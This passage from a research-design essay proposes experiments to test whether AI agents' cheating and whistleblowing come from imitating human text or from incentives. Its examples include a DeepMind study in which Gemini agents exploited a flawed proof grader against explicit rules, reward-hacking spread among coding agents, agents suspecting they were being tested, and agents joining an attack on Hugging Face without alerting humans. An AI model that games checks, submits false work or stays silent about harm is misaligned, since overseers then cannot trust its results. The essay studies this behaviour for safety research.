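In a natural experiment, an event that researchers didn't arrange changes the agents' conditions. One began on January 31, when a security breach took Moltbook offline until February 3. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The site had canceled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

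In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that people steered such agents. However, Li also reports that the share of agents with regular timing rose from 9.2% before the outage to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents returning first. The two accounts contradict each other about which agents came back first. And because every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention but doesn't show that the owner wrote the posts.

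Li also argues that the themes that declined after the outage had depended on people. Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% of content to 0.18%. But the phrase "my human", which came from Moltbook's own instructions, fell more steeply, from 17.2% to 4.4%. Loss of novelty or the arrival of many new agents could explain both declines.

Changes to the site's rules give clearer results. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes, then compared behavior in the days before and after each. When the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent. When the instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community, such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Total posting was also falling, so their share of the community's posts dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

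These effects are large, but they are not effects of incentives, because a limit makes an action impossible and a ban is an instruction. To learn about incentives, we would need the rewards for a behavior to change while the instructions stay the same, as when a site changes how it ranks posts. Suppose that, in half of its communities, a site began ranking posts higher if they included sources. If the share of posts with sources rose from 10% to 22% in those communities and from 10% to 14% in the others, the new ranking would account for about 8 points of the 12-point increase, provided the two halves had been following similar trends.

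Even then, the agents might not be seeking a better rank. The new ranking would also show them more posts with sources, and the wiki agents tended to copy what they could see. An experimenter could avoid this problem by upvoting randomly chosen posts without letting the votes affect the feed. *Good Question!* (2026), a study of human contributors to a website, used experimental upvotes in a similar way and found that they did not attract more votes from other users.

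### Records a platform would need to keep

| Record | What it would help researchers detect |
|---|---|
| Every version of each agent's prompt and the site's instructions | Behavior that the owner or the site asked for |
| What triggered each action: the schedule, a mention or a message from the owner | Steering at the moment of posting |
| The model behind each account, and a coded identity for its owner | Accounts that are not independent cases |
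| The posts, votes and scores in the agent's prompt before it wrote | Copying from the page, and votes the agent never saw |
| The date of every change to rules, ranking and feeds | Shifts that came from the site, not the agents |

The wiki preserved part of the fourth record. Researchers could reconstruct which pages and recent edits were available to an agent before it wrote, but not which ones it read. With all the records, a researcher could rerun the same model with the same prompt and page, change only the votes, and see whether it writes something different.

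## A full test plan for cheating and whistleblowing among research agents

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind set 100 AI agents to work on mathematics problems. Some of the agents cheated, and others tried to stop them. Unlike the people who studied Moltbook, these researchers could change the rules and run the experiment again. They chose the model, the prompts and the scoring, so another team could also rebuild the experiment and change one part at a time.

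### What the agents did

All 100 agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The statements ranged from easy exercises to open questions. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that the agents could post on a public board, send private messages, and read a shared library that automatically received every proof the grader accepted. The system prompt forbade cheating and included a warning that any attempt to bypass the check would earn no credit.

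In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 problems. One agent then discovered a flaw in the grader. Other agents learned to exploit it from the library and later from messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs for the remaining 34 problems. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
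| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and warned peers, complained to the organizers or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working without learning of the flaw |

The 14% in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* is a share of all 100 agents, but those unaware of the flaw never had to decide whether to exploit it. Of the 38 that knew about it, 14 (37%) cheated and 24 (63%) objected. This split doesn't show some overlap in behavior, since a few agents that converted to cheating still sent the organizers ideas for repairing the grader.

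### The explanation from competitive pressure

The DeepMind researchers think competitive pressure led the converts to cheat. The first agent to submit got permanent credit for the problem, so an honest agent could work on a long proof and lose the credit to one that cheated with almost no effort. According to the technology site tbreak, one convert tried to beat the cheaters "with math alone" but gave up after they kept taking its problems. Another saw false proofs accepted and wrote that the warning in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff".

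Those two agents described different incentives. Losing problems to cheaters makes honesty less rewarding, while seeing cheaters go unpunished makes cheating seem less risky. Either could have changed an agent's mind, but the only evidence is the order of events and what five agents wrote about themselves. Pressure also doesn't explain why nine agents cheated without hesitating, or why 24 others refused under the same scoring rule.

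Published accounts describe no runs in which problems stayed open to everyone, agents couldn't see false proofs succeed, or the model was an earlier checkpoint of Gemini or came from another developer. Without such comparisons, imitation explains the results as well as incentives do, because human text contains many stories of honest competitors who start cheating once their rivals do. The same split appeared in independent runs, so it was probably not due to chance, but repeating the same setup can't distinguish between the two explanations.

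All the agents had the same weights, so training can explain why the model was capable of both cheating and complaining, but not why one agent cheated and another complained. That difference must come from chance, from what each agent had seen, or from the prompts. The prompts gave agents random personas from different fields of mathematics and presented them as peers at a scientific conference, so when one agent wrote "This conference is a sham!", at least the idea of a conference came from its instructions.

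### Four behaviors, four sets of predictions

"Cheating and whistleblowing" covers at least four behaviors, and they may not have the same origin.

| Behavior | Imitation predicts | Incentives predict |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Agents cheat in situations where people in stories do, even if it earns nothing extra | Agents cheat more as the advantage over honest work grows |
| Copying a cheat | Agents join in once cheating looks normal, even if it earns no credit | Agents copy mainly the cheats they expect to earn credit |
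| Reporting a cheat | Agents report even when this costs them credit and can't restore any | Reports become more common when they pay and rarer when they cost |
| Boycotting | Agents stop work even when nobody will notice and problems are still open | Agents stop only when work no longer pays or when stopping could win a concession |

The best evidence on copying comes from programming tasks in which agents were told not to circumvent a defective test. In one team experiment from Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), 94% of agents cheated after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. These figures, taken from Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), suggest that agents copy what they see succeed.

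Cheating also spread when agents weren't shown that it had succeeded. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw code from six neighbors and no code carried an "accepted" label. After one planted agent began cheating, the share of cheaters on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and those without one 2% of the time. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, though no agent had seen a cheat to copy. The network result suggests copying, but the second result fits a response to incentives, since an agent might well conclude from those failures that honest work won't succeed.

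Reporting may have been partly self-interested. If the organizers had struck out the false proofs, honest agents could have competed for 34 more problems, and one whistleblower demanded that. But a single successful report would have reopened the problems for everyone, so each agent had some reason to let others report. Incentives alone therefore don't easily explain why 24 agents objected.

Details that are of no use to an agent would be better evidence of imitation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri, 2026) found that human whistleblowers often had to overcome a fear of retaliation and that reporting often harmed their careers. An agent that wrote about retaliation where nobody could retaliate would almost certainly have taken the idea from human text. Beri also found that people tended to turn to more independent outsiders as a case went on. The same behavior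 in an agent would be weaker evidence of imitation, because any agent whose first complaint fails has a reason to try someone else.

OpenAI's agents behaved very differently from DeepMind's. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) recounts that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that the evaluation group METR found no agent that tried to alert humans in the transcripts it reviewed. The two companies' models learned from much of the same human text, so reading about whistleblowers is not enough to make agents report. However, DeepMind's agents had a channel for complaints.

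A boycott is hard to interpret once the problems have run out, because an agent that stops then gives up nothing. The experimenter should therefore count an agent as boycotting only if it stops while there are still unsolved problems it could solve.

### The arms of the experiment

An arm is a set of runs under one condition. The baseline arm keeps DeepMind's scoring, library and message board, but the experimenter plants a false proof at a fixed time and shows it to 40 randomly chosen agents. Without this step, an arm could look more honest just because fewer of its agents heard about the flaw. A few extra runs without a planted proof would show how often agents discover the flaw themselves.

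| Arm | What changes from the baseline | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems | Every agent that proves a problem gets full credit, whoever was first | Outside laboratory |
| Hidden scores | Agents see peers' proofs but not their scores | Outside laboratory |
| Rewarded or costly reporting | A confirmed report adds credit or takes it away | Outside laboratory |
| Several lineages | Models from different developers | Outside laboratory |
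| Training stages | Base, demonstration-trained and reward-trained checkpoints | Outside laboratory for published checkpoints; only the developer for Gemini |
| Retrained models | Smaller models trained without stories of whistleblowing | A developer, or an outside laboratory with a large budget |

With open problems, an honest agent no longer loses credit to a faster cheater. If competitive pressure made the converts cheat, most of them should stay honest in this arm. The exploiters might keep cheating, because a false proof still takes less work than a real one.

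Hiding scores conceals both who is ahead and whether the grader accepts false proofs. The experimenter should run one version that hides only the ranking and another that also hides which proofs passed. In the second version, the library has to include rejected proofs, or an agent could infer that everything in it had passed.

Agents can infer from a reward for reporting that the organizers want reports, so a rise in reporting could come from obedience. A control group should hear that the organizers welcome reports but that reporting doesn't change anyone's score. Only the difference between that group and the rewarded one is evidence of an incentive effect. The version in which reporting puts the agent at a disadvantage is more informative, because an agent that reports at a loss, with no prospect of regaining credit, isn't doing so for the credit.

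Google DeepMind has already tested something similar. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes a follow-up with newer Gemini models, more than 200 simulations and 37 conditions. Without tools for enforcing the rules, 44% to 50% of proofs were false. With the tools, agents had every false proof retracted and every offender expelled, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. But expulsion also makes further cheating impossible, so this doesn't cleanly test whether agents cheat less when cheating no longer benefits them.

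A developer could go further and train agents on the payoffs for reporting. Casheekar and Tangirala did this with small neural networks that had never seen human text, and their work shows how such a test can mislead. In their game, a task needs the silence of all its witnesses, and the team earns a reward for each completed task, safe or not. Audits fine agents that stay silent about unsafe tasks. If every agent stays silent with probability $p$ and each task has $k$ witnesses, the team's expected reward from unsafe tasks is

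$$J(p) = Bp^k - Dp$$

where $B$ is the total value of the tasks and $D$ is the expected total in fines if everyone stays silent. With $B = 1$, $D = 1.5$ and $k = 4$, universal silence earns −0.5 and universal reporting earns 0, so reporting is better. But if a silent team starts to report 10% of the time, its reward falls to 0.9⁴ − 1.35, or about −0.69. The few reports stop many tasks while most agents still risk fines. Training that moves in small steps therefore pushes the team back toward silence, unless agents already report more than about 28% of the time.

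In the experiments, agents that shared one network and acted independently failed to recover from silence in all 48 runs. With the same audit budget, agents that all acted on a single random draw recovered in all 48. So if trained agents stay silent, that doesn't show that silence brings the highest reward.

All of these arms also need a clear rule. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%, while two Claude models never did. Threats and repeated failure had no effect that survived correction for multiple testing. With one added sentence stating that the specification takes priority over the tests, the models did not cheat in any of 280 further episodes. Much of the apparent cheating may have been uncertainty about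 which instruction to follow. DeepMind's rule against bypassing verification was more explicit, but an experimenter should still ask agents beforehand whether a false proof that passes verification counts as a solution.

The choice of models matters because an experimental arm can't lower a rate that is already 0% or raise one that is already 100%. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 78.3% of DeepSeek agents cheated when a peer sent no message, 98.3% after a message from a cheating peer, and 45.0% after one from an honest peer. The Claude models never cheated and two others nearly always did, whatever the peer wrote. A short pilot can identify models whose rates could either rise or fall. The excluded models are still useful for comparing lineages.

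Base models can't manage an hour of research, so to compare training stages, the experimenter can give each checkpoint the same saved library and messages and ask for a single next action. The retrained models will also be too small for research mathematics, so they need either easier problems or the same single-action test. Their control could be a model trained on stories rewritten so that an auditor, not an employee, uncovers the fraud.

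A university group could afford to run the payoff arms. Ozer and Nti paid $20.56 for 240 short episodes, or about 8.6 cents each, and *More than Independent* (2026) describes groups of up to 128 copies of models whose weights anyone can download. Research agents work much longer, but if each cost 100 times as much as a short episode, a run with 100 agents would cost about $860.

### Why the run counts, not the agent

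If one agent posts a false proof early, dozens of others may see it, and if no agent posts one, all of them may stay honest. The behavior of the 100 agents in a run is therefore correlated. If the correlation between informed agents in the same run is 0.15, then by the correction used earlier for models from the same developer, 40 informed agents provide as much information as 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.15), or about six, independent agents.

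In Vaid's study, cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly connected networks and 26% in clustered ones. The design had little power to detect such a difference because it included only 12 networks, even though they contained thousands of agents.

The experimenter should calculate one number per run, such as the share of the 40 informed agents that cheat, and compare those numbers between arms. For a standard test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

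$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. Suppose 37% of informed agents cheat in the baseline and the standard deviation is 20 points, a guess that a pilot should replace. Detecting a fall of 20 points then takes 16 runs per arm, and detecting a fall of 10 points takes 63. At $860 a run, comparing two arms would cost about $27,000 in the first case and $108,000 in the second.

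Adding agents to each run does little to reduce the number of runs needed. In the first calculation, doubling the informed agents per run from 40 to 80 would reduce the runs needed per arm from 16 to 15. DeepMind's follow-up averaged five or six simulations per condition. With the same standard deviation, that would be enough to detect a difference of about 34 points, but not one of 10.

Runs on a single set of problems can mislead too. On a second programming problem, none of Vaid's 3,055 agents cheated, so each arm should use several sets of problems. Casheekar and Tangirala similarly base their margins of error on differences between whole networks of witnesses rather than between individual agents.

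### Combining the results

The experimenter can't tell from any single arm where a behavior came from, so they need to combine the evidence from all of them, using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a result if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is true. All the values below are invented and concern only cheating.

| Result | Chance if incentives | Chance if imitation | Ratio |
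|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating falls when problems stay open | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Hiding scores makes little difference | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Cheating is rare in the base model and common after reward training | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

Someone who started with even odds would multiply them by 3, 0.5 and 4 and end at 6 to 1 in favor of incentives, a probability of about 86%. Someone who had thought imitation four times as likely would end at 1.5 to 1. The experimenter should write down the chances before the runs, because it is easy to find reasons afterward why one explanation predicted the result.

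The 6 to 1 ratio compares only incentives alone with imitation alone. Suppose a mixture of both would produce the three results with chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. Multiplying each explanation's chances gives 0.21 for the mixture, 0.144 for incentives alone and 0.024 for imitation alone. If all three explanations were equally likely at the start, the mixture would now be the most likely at 56%, followed by incentives alone at 38% and imitation alone at 6%.

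The ratios can be multiplied only if, under each explanation, one result doesn't make another more or less likely. Tests that share a flaw break this condition. Suppose two arms each favor incentives by 4 to 1, which would multiply to 16 to 1. If both arms used the same ambiguous rule, and agents that misread it would produce both results, the second result is nearly certain given the first, whichever explanation is true. Its ratio is therefore close to 1, and the total stays near 4 to 1.

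Arms can also share a flaw if their agents suspect they are being tested. One DeepMind whistleblower guessed that the organizers had planted the open problems to test for exploitation and alignment. If many agents guess this, changing the scoring may have little effect in any arm, and several results would seem to favor imitation for the same reason. Using different rule wordings, problem sets and graders makes the arms more independent. If two arms must share a weakness, the experimenter should give their joint result a single ratio.

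### Reading the pattern

The experimenter should apply the decision table to each of the four behaviors separately, because incentives could produce cheating while boycotts are copied from humans. A behavior "barely changes" only if the data rule out a change large enough to matter. With 16 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the experimenter could find no difference and still miss a 10-point effect. With 63 runs per arm, the margin is about 7 points.

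| When the payoffs change | When a model trains without the examples | Other results that would fit | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behavior barely changes | It becomes rarer than in the control model | The base model already shows it, with human details that serve no purpose | Imitation |
| The behavior follows the payoffs, even where people would act differently | It stays about as common | It grows with real rewards but not random ones, and learners without human text develop it too | Incentives |
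| The behavior follows the payoffs | It becomes rarer than in the control model | Reward training strengthens it most in models that have seen examples | Both |
| The behavior barely changes | It stays about as common | It depends on the persona or the wording of the rule, or varies unpredictably between runs | Neither |
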